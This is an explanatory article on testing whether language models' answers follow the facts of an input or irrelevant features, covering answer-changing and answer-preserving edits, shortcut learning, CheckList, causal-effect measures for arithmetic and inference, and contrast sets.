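# Sensitivity and robustness: testing whether a model's answers follow the truth or irrelevant features of the input

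## What sensitivity and robustness mean, and what accuracy leaves out

Sensitivity and robustness are two criteria for finding out what an artificial intelligence model's answers depend on. These are mostly language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, and versions of them that also take images. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. But a model can get a question right by using the facts that settle it, or by using something else in the text or image that happens to point to the same answer, and both count equally toward accuracy. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to edit the input and see whether the answer changes.

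The correct answer to an input, its *ground truth*, depends only on the facts that the input states or shows. An *answer-changing edit* is a small change to the input that changes the correct answer. A model shows *sensitivity* if it switches to the new correct answer; repeating the old one is a *failure to update*. An *answer-preserving edit* is a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. A model shows *robustness* if its own answer also stays the same; giving a different answer is an *unwarranted change*. This usage follows *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* by Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), who describe sensitivity as "correct responsiveness" and measure both properties as causal effects of parts of a problem on the answer.

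### One problem, three ways of answering

Stolfo and colleagues illustrate their method with a school problem. Mark has 12 trees in his backyard and plants 13 more. How many trees will he have? The answer is 25. If Mark plants 30 instead of 13, the answer becomes 42, so that edit is answer-changing. If the text also mentions that a neighbour has 7 trees, the answer is still 25, so that edit is answer-preserving. We can imagine three responders, one that works the problem out, one that replies "25" to everything, and one that adds every number in the text.

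| Responder | Original (correct: 25) | Mark plants 30 (correct: 42) | Neighbour's 7 trees added (correct: 25) | Sensitive? | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 25 | 42 | 25 | yes | yes |
| Always says 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | no | yes |
| Adds every number | 25 | 42 | 32 | yes | no |

All three responders get the original question right, so accuracy on it doesn't distinguish them. Both edits are needed, because the responder that adds everything would pass if a tester only changed Mark's numbers, and the one that always says 25 would pass if the tester only brought in the neighbour.

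Sensitivity requires the right new answer, so a responder that went from 25 to 40 when Mark planted 30 trees has reacted to the edit without showing sensitivity. Robustness requires only an unchanged answer, so a responder that says 26 with or without the neighbour is perfectly robust even though it is wrong both times. A robustness score therefore means little without the accuracy next to it. Both properties also depend on which edits the tester tries. The responder that adds every number would stay at 25 if Mark became Maria or the trees became apples, and a tester who tried only those edits would call it robust.

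Any benchmark with varied answers would expose a responder that always says 25. A more realistic case is a model that recognises a familiar problem and reproduces the familiar solution. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) looked for this in six leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They swapped pivotal words in 50 programming exercises from the practice site LeetCode, such as "max" for "min", and ran the models' programs against the tests for the unedited exercises. About 46% of the programs still passed, which means they solved the original problem instead of the edited one. When the researchers instead deleted 90% of the description, around 85% of the programs still passed if the function to be written kept its descriptive name. With a neutral name the median fell to 65%, which suggests that the descriptive name often prompted the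 models to reproduce the familiar solution.

The other 54% of programs after a word swap give a generous estimate of sensitivity, because a program can fail the old tests without solving the new problem, and the models failed 8 to 15% of the exercises before any edit.

Research on questions with no agreed correct answer also needs both criteria. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), distractors, irrelevant details and earlier chat measurably changed the models' output but mostly not its moral content. That is a good result for robustness, but a model that gave the same generic reply to every case would have looked even more robust. Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026), in *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, therefore require both properties and call the combination selective robustness. In their pilot,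 a model plays a hospital manager who decides whether to send emergency supplies to another hospital. The manager should be more willing to send them if the two hospitals share a regional supply arrangement, and the layout of the prompt (the text given to the model) should make no difference. GPT-5.6 Terra responded strongly to the arrangement when given enough context about it. Yet in one condition where the hospitals had separate arrangements, it put the probability of a transfer at 89.9% for one wording and at no more than 0.9% for three others that the researchers intended to mean the same. No human raters had checked that the four wordings were equivalent, but subtle differences in meaning are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

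### Spurious features and shortcut learning

A *spurious feature* is a part of the input that influences the model's answer but does not help determine the correct one. The neighbour's 7 trees are a spurious feature for the responder that adds every number, but not for the other two. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on both the model and the question.

Models pick up such habits in training through shortcut learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In a toy experiment, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons were smaller and always in the other two corners. The network could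 therefore tell them apart equally well by shape, number of white pixels or position. All three rules would also work on test pictures drawn from the same source, because those share the same coincidences. The network learned position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

Researchers usually split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part. Accuracy on the test part can't show whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature that accompanies the right answer throughout the collection, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't help. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass and few of the other photographs do, a model that detects only grass will score well at identifying cows, however many photographs there are.

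A well-known example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or leaves it open. To build large datasets for the task, researchers showed premises to paid online workers and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier never saw the premises, which the task requires, but it still chose the right label for 67% of the test items in the dataset SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. It could do this because the workers' wording differed by label. They often used words like "nobody" and "never" to contradict a premise, and they tended to add a purpose or a cause when writing a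 sentence that the premise left open.

A clue in the data does not prove that a given model relies on it, so Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items by whether their premise-blind classifier had got them right. The best full system they tried scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap is evidence that the system relied on the clues, but it is an imprecise measure of how much, because the remaining items may also be harder for other reasons. Even on those items, the system scored far above chance. The 2018 systems are obsolete, but the clues remain in the dataset. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a classifier that saw only hypotheses again learned "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction.

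### CheckList

Testing with pairs avoids having to guess what a model relies on. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) matched each question with two similar pictures that call for different answers, so a model that ignores the picture must get at least one wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned edits of both kinds into CheckList, a general scheme for testing language software. CheckList draws on metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for cases where nobody knows the right output for a given input but it is clear how two outputs should be related.

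In CheckList's *invariance tests*, the tester edits an input without changing the correct answer and checks that the prediction stays the same. In its *directional expectation tests*, the tester makes an edit that should change the prediction in a known way and checks that it does. Both tests compare predictions with each other, so they work on unlabelled text. A third type, the *minimum functionality test*, is a small set of simple examples with known answers.

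Ribeiro and colleagues applied the scheme to commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet addressed to an airline should not affect the rating, but it changed the rating from Google's service in 20.8% of cases. Adding an insult such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet should not make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases for Google's service.

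The insult test is weaker than a test of sensitivity. A service fails it only if its rating rises by more than 0.1, so a service that gave every tweet the same rating would pass it, along with every invariance test. Other directional tests in CheckList do require a specific answer. One set tests whether models can judge if two questions from the website Quora are duplicates, a task on which the language models BERT and RoBERTa had scored about 91%, better than people do. If a tester replaces a name in both questions, the model's answer should not change, but if the tester replaces it in only one, the model should answer that the questions are not duplicates.

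BERT wrongly changed its verdict on 11.8% of edits of the first kind and wrongly called the questions duplicates on 35.1% of the second. RoBERTa's error rates were 9.4% and 30.1%. Both models were much more robust to names than sensitive to them, and a single accuracy figure of 91% did not show this.

CheckList has stayed useful longer than the models whose failures it revealed. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's edits to large language models, and Greiche and colleagues took the idea of selective robustness from CheckList's distinction between invariance tests and directional tests.

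### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" has several other established uses, and in the literature closest to this subject it names a fault. *Prompt sensitivity* is the tendency of a model's answers to change with the phrasing, layout or spelling of a request whose meaning stays the same, which in the terms used above is a lack of robustness. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats it as a synonym for brittleness. It reports that a single change of this kind to the benchmark questions altered the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, and that such changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a given model's performance. Readers who see the phrase "highly sensitive model" therefore need to check which sense is meant.

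In medicine, the sensitivity of a diagnostic test is its true positive rate, the share of people with a disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies similar measures to edits of a patient's description. Some edits should change a model's medical recommendation, and others, such as a new name for the patient, should not. The true positive rate is the share of the first group after which a statistical test detects a change in the model's responses, and the false positive rate is the same share for the second group. A low false positive rate corresponds to robustness. The true positive rate corresponds more loosely to the model's sensitivity, because it counts any detectable change, including a change from the right drug to a wrong one.

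Signal detection theory uses the word for the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, whatever the observer's general readiness to say yes. The theory describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes some threshold. From the hit rate *H* (reports when there is a signal) and the false alarm rate *FA* (reports when there is none), Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compute

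d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the observer separates the two kinds of case, and the criterion c how reluctant the observer is to report anything. An observer with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. Another with 50% hits and 5% false alarms has almost the same d′, 1.64, but a c of 0.82: equally discerning, much more cautious. Dong and colleagues found such a contrast between two small models that had to decide when to call an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, yet one rarely called the tool and the other called it most of the time.

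If a changed answer counts as reporting a signal, d′ combines sensitivity and robustness into one number. A model that changed its answer after 70% of the edits that change the correct answer and 70% of the edits that don't would have a d′ of zero.

Philosophers use "sensitivity" for a condition on knowledge, that the person would not believe *p* if *p* were false. Robert Nozick proposed it in 1981 with a second condition, that the person would believe *p* if *p* were true. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint, shows why the first condition is not enough. Suppose someone is floating in a tank, and its operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is in a tank. His belief is true, and he would not hold it if he were not there. But he does not know where he is, because the operators could as easily have given him a different belief. Nozick says that a true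 belief "tracks the truth" when it meets both conditions. He used the word sensitivity for both, but Becker and Black, in *The resilience of sensitivity*, explain that later writers kept it for the first and that the second is called adherence. Some recent work on language models uses these terms more loosely. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, uses "truth-tracking" to mean a patterned support for getting things right, and contrasts this with Nozick's conditions.

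The two conditions roughly match the two criteria. A model breaks the first condition if it repeats its old answer after an answer-changing edit has made that answer false, and the second if it abandons a true answer after an answer-preserving edit. But the details differ. Nozick's first condition only requires giving up the false belief, so a model that replied "I don't know" when Mark planted 30 trees would satisfy it, while sensitivity requires the new answer, 42. His conditions apply to beliefs that are true to begin with, whereas a model can be robust in a wrong answer. He considers the situations closest to the actual one, while a tester can use any edit that seems useful. More important, Nozick varies the world, and a person's evidence may fail to vary with it, which gives scepticism its force. A tester varies the input, which fixes the ground truth, so the model always has the deciding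 facts in front of it. Becker and Black also report a limit from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush: no possible situation makes a logical truth false, so the first condition cannot test whether someone knows one. The same goes for arithmetic, since a tester can change how many trees Mark plants but not what 12 and 13 add up to.

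## Separating wanted from unwanted effects with a causal graph

Suppose a word problem is changed so that Mark plants 30 trees instead of 13, and a model's answer changes. The model may have worked out the new sum, or it may have reacted to the number 30 in some other way. To separate these cases, Stolfo and colleagues draw a causal graph for arithmetic word problems, where an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first can change the second. They mark the routes by which a problem should affect the answer, then choose pairs of problems that let them estimate how much influence reaches the answer by other routes.

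### The graph

A word problem consists of a list of numbers, the operands N, and a text template T with gaps for them. In the running example the operands are 12 and 13. The template carries two kinds of information. One is the set of operations O, here a single addition. The other is the surface wording S, which is everything that has no bearing on the arithmetic, such as Mark, the backyard and the trees. The correct result G depends only on the operations and the operands:

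G = f_O(N), here 12 + 13 = 25.

The model's answer R may depend on anything in the problem, so the graph has both wanted and unwanted routes to it:

- Wanted: N → G → R and O → G → R. The numbers and operations affect the answer by way of the correct result.
- Unwanted: N → R, O → R and S → R. The numbers, operations or wording affect the answer without going through the correct result.

The arrow from G to R means that the model's answer follows the correct result, by whatever internal process, even though the model never sees G. For a model that solves the problem, the graph has only the wanted routes to R. For one that always answers 25, it has no arrows into R. If a model gives round answers more often when the problem contains a round number, the graph has a direct arrow from N to R.

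The wanted part of the graph is based on a simple account in which people solve such problems by working out which operations the text calls for and applying them to the numbers. Stolfo and colleagues do not claim to know that people do this. Their method doesn't depend on it, because the rules of arithmetic guarantee that the correct answer G depends only on the numbers N and the operations O.

### Total and direct effects

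An *intervention* sets one part of the problem to a new value and leaves the other parts alone. Because the tester chooses the new value, it isn't correlated with the other parts. In an existing collection, problems with large numbers might also have longer texts or more multiplications, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of the numbers' size.

The *total causal effect* of the operands is the average change in the model's answer when the tester replaces them with others and keeps the text. It includes every route from N to R. The *direct causal effect* is the average change when the tester replaces the operands but keeps the correct result the same. In symbols,

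TCE(N on R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from P(N),

DCE(N → R) = E[δ(P, P′)], with new operands drawn from P(N | G).

Here P is the model's probability distribution over possible answers before the intervention, P′ is the distribution afterwards, and δ is a measure of the distance between them. The two formulas differ only in how the tester picks the new operands.

Suppose that Mark has 5 trees and plants 20. The correct answer, G, is still 25, so the new operands cannot have affected R through G. If the model's answer changes to 24, N must have affected R directly. Resampling the operands with G fixed therefore isolates the unwanted path.

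Stolfo and colleagues suggest that a direct effect might come from how often particular numbers appear in the training text. But it can also come from ordinary calculation errors. A model that reliably adds 5 and 20 but sometimes gets 12 plus 13 wrong will show a direct effect, even if it has no bias specific to the number 12.

The tester can also intervene on the text in two ways. Replacing the template with another that calls for the same operations gives the direct effect of the wording, DCE(S → R), and replacing it with one that calls for different operations gives the total effect of the text, TCE(T on R). Nobody can change only the operations, because a text that calls for subtraction has to differ in wording from one that calls for addition. Stolfo and colleagues therefore compare the two effects to estimate roughly how much the operations matter. The comparison can't separate the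 wanted influence of the operations from the unwanted route O → R, such as a tendency to give small answers to every subtraction problem.

These are condensed versions of their own examples:

| Effect | First problem | Second problem | Correct answers | Ideal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, numbers | Ruby shares 87 candies among 29 friends | Ruby shares 35 candies among 5 friends | 3, then 7 | large |
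| Direct, numbers | A school has 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | It has 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 both times | none |
| Total, text | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles; how many has Charles? | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17, then 29 | large |
| Direct, wording | A shop orders 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 17 friends take a ride that costs 6 tickets each | 102 both times | none |

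The wording interventions replace the whole story, so a direct effect of S is weak evidence of how often a light paraphrase would change the model's answer.

### Two ways to measure a change

The simpler distance measure is *change of prediction*, which is 1 if the intervention changes the model's most probable answer and 0 if it does not. Its average over many pairs is the share of pairs in which the answer changed. This average should be near 1 for a total effect and near 0 for a direct effect.

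This measure counts any new answer, right or wrong, so when Mark plants 30 trees, changing the answer to 40 counts as much as changing it to 42. A model whose answers were always one too high would get perfect scores, with a total effect of 1 and a direct effect of 0, without ever being right. For a model that picked numbers at random, both effects would be close to 1. Comparing the two effects therefore reveals random answers but not systematically wrong ones.

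The second measure, *relative change in confidence*, does use the correct results. If g is the correct result before the intervention and g′ the one after it, then

δ_rcc = ½ × [ (P(g) − P′(g)) / P′(g) + (P′(g′) − P(g′)) / P(g′) ].

When Mark plants 30 trees, g is 25 and g′ is 42. Suppose the model's probability for 25 falls from 0.6 to 0.1, and its probability for 42 rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The first term is 0.5/0.1 = 5, the second is 0.45/0.05 = 9, and their mean is 7.

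A switch to 40 would add nothing to the second term unless the probability of 42 also rose. But the measure has no upper limit and can be large even when the model's behavior has barely changed. If the probability of 42 rose from 0.0001 to 0.01, the second term would be 99, although the model would still almost never answer 42.

The measure also gives different values for the two kinds of edit when the probabilities change by the same factor. After an answer-preserving edit, g and g′ are the same number, and the formula reduces to (k − 1)²/2k, where k is the factor by which the probability of that number rose or fell. After an answer-changing edit that divides the probability of the old result by k and multiplies that of the new one by k, the value is k − 1. For k = 2, the values are 0.25 and 1. For k = 1.1, they are about 0.0045 and 0.1, so the total effect is 22 times the direct effect.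 A high ratio of total to direct effect on this measure therefore exaggerates how much more strongly a model reacts when the correct answer changes.

### What the experiments of 2022 and 2023 found

Stolfo and colleagues took 437 templates with two operands and 307 with three from three public collections of school problems, ASDiv-A, MAWPS and SVAMP. They turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the next thing the model wrote would be its answer. All numbers were whole and no larger than 300. For each kind of intervention, they generated 500 pairs per template for most models, but only 20 for the largest ones to save costs.

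They tested thirteen GPT-type models: five versions of GPT-2, four open models from the research group EleutherAI, and four GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They later added three sizes of Meta's LLaMA, plus Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained on instructions. The confidence figures for GPT-3 are approximate because OpenAI's interface showed at most the 100 most likely continuations of a text.

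The smallest models barely reacted to either kind of edit. The smallest GPT-2 favoured particular results, such as 10, 20 and 30, whatever the operands were. Somewhat larger models changed their answers more, but about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. Two of the EleutherAI models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, looked much better on relative change in confidence, where the total effect of the numbers was 30 and 1,000 times the direct effect. However, the two effects were still almost equal on change of prediction. The way the confidence measure is calculated may explain part of this discrepancy.

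GPT-3 Davinci-003 behaved very differently. Measured by change of prediction, its total and direct effects differed by 84% for the numbers and by 76% for the text. The direct effect of the numbers was 0.17, so its answer must have changed in nearly all the pairs where it should have and in 17% of those where it should not. The Davinci models also reacted more to irrelevant changes of wording than to irrelevant changes of number, while the models without instruction training did the reverse.

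With three operands, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87, meaning that it gave different answers in 87% of pairs with the same correct result. Stolfo and colleagues describe this as brittleness, but a rough calculation suggests that ordinary errors could produce it. Suppose a model is right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and no two wrong answers coincide. Its answer then stays the same after an answer-preserving edit only if it is right both times, so the direct effect is 1 − *p*². An accuracy of 91% gives a direct effect of 0.17, and an accuracy of 36% gives 0.87. The total effect would be 1 in both cases. Real errors don't fit these assumptions exactly, but readers should consider the model's accuracy before attributing a direct effect to a spurious feature. Davinci-003 also had to answer without writing down any intermediate steps.

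Among the LLaMA models, the gap between the total and direct effects of the numbers grew with size. Training on instructions helped less than the Davinci results might have suggested. Both effects were lower in Alpaca than in the LLaMA model it came from, so Alpaca had become more robust but less sensitive, as happens when a model changes its answers less often. The gap between the effects rose only from 9.0% to 9.5%. Alpaca's instructions covered tasks like writing emails, and Stolfo and colleagues suspect that training on reasoning would have helped more.

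Two checks support the method. First, templates on which a model was more accurate tended to show larger total effects and smaller direct effects, though the correlations were modest. Accuracy correlated with the total effects of numbers (0.24) and text (0.49), and negatively with the direct effects of numbers (−0.26) and wording (−0.36). Second, when the researchers deleted the question from each problem, the total and direct effects became about equal, as they should if the problem no longer specified what to calculate.

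### Later models

These numbers are out of date, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on the models of 2026. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the framework's two lead authors, repeats the original results. The closest successor is an experiment in *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) on twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.

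Han and colleagues first kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly. For example, in "What is 50 times 20?", they hid either the number 50, which leaves the question without a definite answer, or the word "is", which leaves the answer at 1,000. They measured how often the output changed in each case and subtracted the second rate from the first. They call the difference an approximate *direct* effect, referring to the effect of the question's meaning, whereas Stolfo and colleagues use "direct" for the unwanted effects.

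The difference was positive for most models across five tasks in arithmetic, logic and common sense, and zero for a copy of Llama 3 with random weights. Meaning mattered more than wording for the GPT and Claude models, while the open models were more affected by wording, but less so as they got larger. The pattern agrees with what Stolfo and colleagues saw in Davinci-003 and LLaMA. However, these results are weaker evidence of sensitivity, because when the tester hides a number, no new correct answer exists and the model gets credit for any output that differs from the old one. In two of the tasks, Han and colleagues rephrased the questions so that a new answer became correct, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models under test, wrote and checked the rephrased versions.

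They also tested the measure while controlling the spurious feature. They trained Llama 3 to recognise toxic comments, using training sets in which mentions of people's identity were increasingly correlated with toxicity. On test comments with the same correlation, accuracy stayed high while the measured effect of meaning fell.

More recent evidence on changing numbers comes from *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which varies school problems in several languages. Changing the numbers and adding irrelevant context lowered accuracy by at least 6.5 percentage points for every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best performer. The correct answers changed too, so this is not a direct effect. But a model that followed only the operations and operands should not have lost accuracy unless the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

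The original experiment is hard to rerun on leading commercial models because many companies no longer reveal the probabilities behind an answer. The tester can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) did this in *Walk the Talk?* to find out which parts of a question influenced a model. When they asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, it chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, in 70%. Small samples make such estimates unreliable, so they pooled information across questions with a statistical model that assumes similar features have effects of similar size.

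### The same method in language inference

The framework can be applied outside arithmetic, but only to tasks where someone can write down exactly what determines the correct answer. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, found such a task in natural language inference. In their problems, the premise and the hypothesis are the same sentence except for one term. For example, "I do not have any sugar" implies "I do not have any brown sugar".

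Whether the implication holds depends on the relation between the terms, here that brown sugar is a kind of sugar, and on a property of the surrounding sentence called *monotonicity*. In an upward-monotone sentence, such as "I have some brown sugar", a more general term can replace a more specific one and the sentence stays true. In a downward-monotone sentence, such as "I do not have any sugar", the replacement works only in the other direction, from general to specific.

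The graph therefore has two inputs, the context C and the word pair W, where the first graph had a template and a list of numbers. The context has a monotonicity M and a surface wording S, and the word pair has a relation R and a surface wording T. (R and T stood for other things in the arithmetic graph.) The correct label G depends only on M and R, and the model's prediction Y may depend on everything. Rozanova and colleagues sampled four sets of pairs from a dataset whose labels included both M and R:

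- 14,270 pairs with a new context that changes the correct label, for the total effect of the context;
- 20,910 with a new context of the same monotonicity, for the direct effect of its wording;
- 22,640 with a new word pair that changes the correct label, for the total effect of the word pair;
- 25,960 with a new word pair in the same relation, for the direct effect of its wording.

They measured all four effects by change of prediction. The models were related to BERT and had been trained for inference on large benchmark datasets. They also tested versions of two of the larger models, RoBERTa and BART, that had been trained further on HELP, a small dataset made for this kind of logic. The table gives their results for word pairs, their ranking of the models for context, and accuracy on SNLI. SNLI is the dataset with the telltale hypotheses, and its labels are reduced here to "implied" and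 "not implied".

| Model | SNLI accuracy | Total effect, word pair | Direct effect, word pair | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 76.6% | 0.350 | 0.341 | middling |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 0.613 | 0.343 | lowest |
| RoBERTa + HELP | 73.8% | 0.754 | 0.276 | highest |
| BART | 93.5% | 0.618 | 0.342 | low |
| BART + HELP | 72.7% | 0.766 | 0.268 | highest |
| InfoBERT | 95.0% | 0.674 | 0.291 | low |

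BERT changed its prediction in 35% of the pairs where a new word pair changed the correct label and in 34% of those where it did not, so it barely distinguished the two cases. RoBERTa did distinguish them, but it handled context poorly. It was among the most robust models to irrelevant changes of context and the least sensitive to relevant ones, and the total effect of context was even slightly smaller than the direct effect. Rozanova and colleagues attribute the smaller total effect to sampling error, since they drew the two sets of pairs separately. They explain the low sensitivity by saying that RoBERTa treats most contexts as upward-monotone and ignores negation.

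A RoBERTa model trained on data from four benchmarks did no better on context, so adding more of the usual data did not help. Training on HELP improved how the models handled context and made them more robust to irrelevant word pairs, but their SNLI scores fell by about 20 points. Rozanova and colleagues think that any training that discourages shortcuts may lower benchmark scores. Another possible explanation is that the models forgot part of the original task while training on a different one.

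Change of prediction is even easier to misread with only two labels than it is in arithmetic. If the correct label and the model's prediction both change, the model was either right both times or wrong both times, and the measure does not distinguish these cases. A coin toss would score 0.5 on every effect, well above BERT's total effect for word pairs. Even so, the study shows that models with accuracies within two points of each other, such as RoBERTa and InfoBERT, can respond differently to the facts that matter, and that models with much lower benchmark accuracy can respond better than either.

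### Is the graph right?

The method assumes that the tester knows the causal graph. In arithmetic and the inference task, it is safe to assume that the tester knows what determines the correct answer, because fixed rules do. It is less certain that the graph includes everything that could affect the model.

Stolfo and colleagues treat the operands as pure quantities with no surface form. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) gave five open models problems in which the same quantity appeared as a decimal, fraction, percentage or number word, in scientific notation, or in other units. The models got 96.9 to 99.6% of the problems right in standard notation, but gave the same answer across all notations for 85.1 to 98.1% of problems. Part of the shortfall came from unit conversions. One model, Mistral Small 4, scored only 69.9% after them and made 265 errors that were off by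 an exact power of ten. A graph for such tests needs a separate node for notation, like the one Rozanova and colleagues used for the wording of their word pairs.

Numbers that play no part in the solution are another gap. Adding the neighbour's 7 trees to Mark's problem adds both text and a number. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the irrelevant sentences in earlier tests contained numbers, so nobody could tell whether the extra text or the extra numbers had caused the errors. A tester can separate the two effects by adding a sentence about the neighbour that contains no number.

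The biggest change since 2022 is that models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer. The original graph has no place for these written steps, which depend on the problem and can affect the answer. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) notes that each piece of text a language model produces can depend on anything before it. The answer may depend on the steps, on the problem directly, or on both, and researchers have to test which. The total and direct effects of an edit to the problem are still well defined, because they involve only the problem and the final answer, but they no longer show where an unwanted effect arises. For example, if a model answers 24 when Mark has 5 trees and plants 20, it may have written a wrong step, or written the right steps and not followed them.

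To distinguish these, a tester has to intervene on the steps themselves. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) did so in two small Qwen3 models. Editing the text of a step switched the answer to the one the edited step implied in 88.2% of 873 cases. Replacing the model's internal representation of the step while leaving the text unchanged also switched most answers, but the rate was 11.4 percentage points lower on the same items. So the steps did carry most of the influence, but editing the text made their role look somewhat larger than it was inside the model.

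### Can wording be separated from meaning?

The second assumption is that a tester can change the wording without changing the meaning, and that what remains after subtracting the effect of wording comes from the meaning. Han and colleagues explain why no experiment can separate the two effects perfectly. To isolate the effect of meaning, the tester would need a text with the new problem's wording and the old problem's meaning, and no such text exists. They substitute an edit that looks as similar to that text as possible, and the quality of the estimate depends on how similar it is.

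Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, state the objection more generally. Every edit to a text is a *compound treatment* because it changes the feature that the tester cares about and, unavoidably, some of the words, the grammar and the length. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. On this evidence, the changes after the gender swap reflected the model's general instability, not a particular sensitivity to gender.

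Stolfo and colleagues' design partly answers this objection. They measure both the total effect of the text and the direct effect of the wording by replacing one template with another, so both measurements include the general disruption of a new story. Edits of unequal size would have distorted the comparison. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers after paraphrases that altered 5% of the text, and 14% after paraphrases that altered 60% of the text.

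Swapping whole contexts can introduce new unwanted effects, though. One pair in the study by Rozanova and colleagues goes from "You can't live without fruit" to "All fruit study English." The logic is fine, but a model might respond to the oddness of the second sentence as much as to its monotonicity. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) criticizes template tests for assuming that the kind of thing that fills a slot makes no difference, and introduces a test called WhatCounts to check this assumption. If a model gives different answers to the same sum for trees and candies, the direct effect of wording depends on which objects the template's writers chose.

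### Had the models seen the problems?

Stolfo and colleagues assume that the models were not trained on the test problems, which they call a key limitation because all three collections were public. Resampling the numbers helps, because few of the resulting problems can have appeared anywhere in exactly that form. But a model may still have learned the template and which operation it requires. It would then look robust to new operands without having to understand the text. It might do worse on templates it had never seen, and the difference would show up as an effect of wording.

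Familiarity with the original numbers would have the opposite result. If a model had memorised that Mark's 12 and 13 trees make 25, it might do worse with 5 and 20, and the tester would see a direct effect of N. The paired design can therefore also help detect memorisation. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a similar pair of edits, new numbers that change the answer and paraphrases that keep it, to separate recalled answers from reasoning that a model does without writing it down. A model that repeats the old answer after both edits is probably remembering it. The researchers first had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve the edited problems to check that they were still solvable and that only the new numbers changed the answer.

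## Text edits that change the correct answer

Testing sensitivity in text requires pairs of inputs that look almost the same but have different correct answers. Small edits work best because they leave misleading clues from the original in place, and those clues now point to the wrong answer. The tester must also know the new answer for certain. Experts, paid online workers and computer programs can all produce such pairs, at different costs and with different kinds of control.

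### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked researchers who knew a dataset well, in most cases its creators, to edit its test items by hand. The edited versions of one item form its *contrast set*. Formally, a contrast set is a sample of inputs within some small distance of the original, usually chosen so that the correct answer differs. The experts judged for themselves what counted as a small distance.

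One pair comes from a dataset about the order of events. In the original sentence, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so NASA picked her before the progression began. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order.

*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every version correctly, including the original. If each item has just one edited version, this is the same as *pair accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. These are five of the results, in percent:

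| Task | Score on originals | Score on edited versions | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Questions that need arithmetic on a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Is a sentence about two photographs true? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

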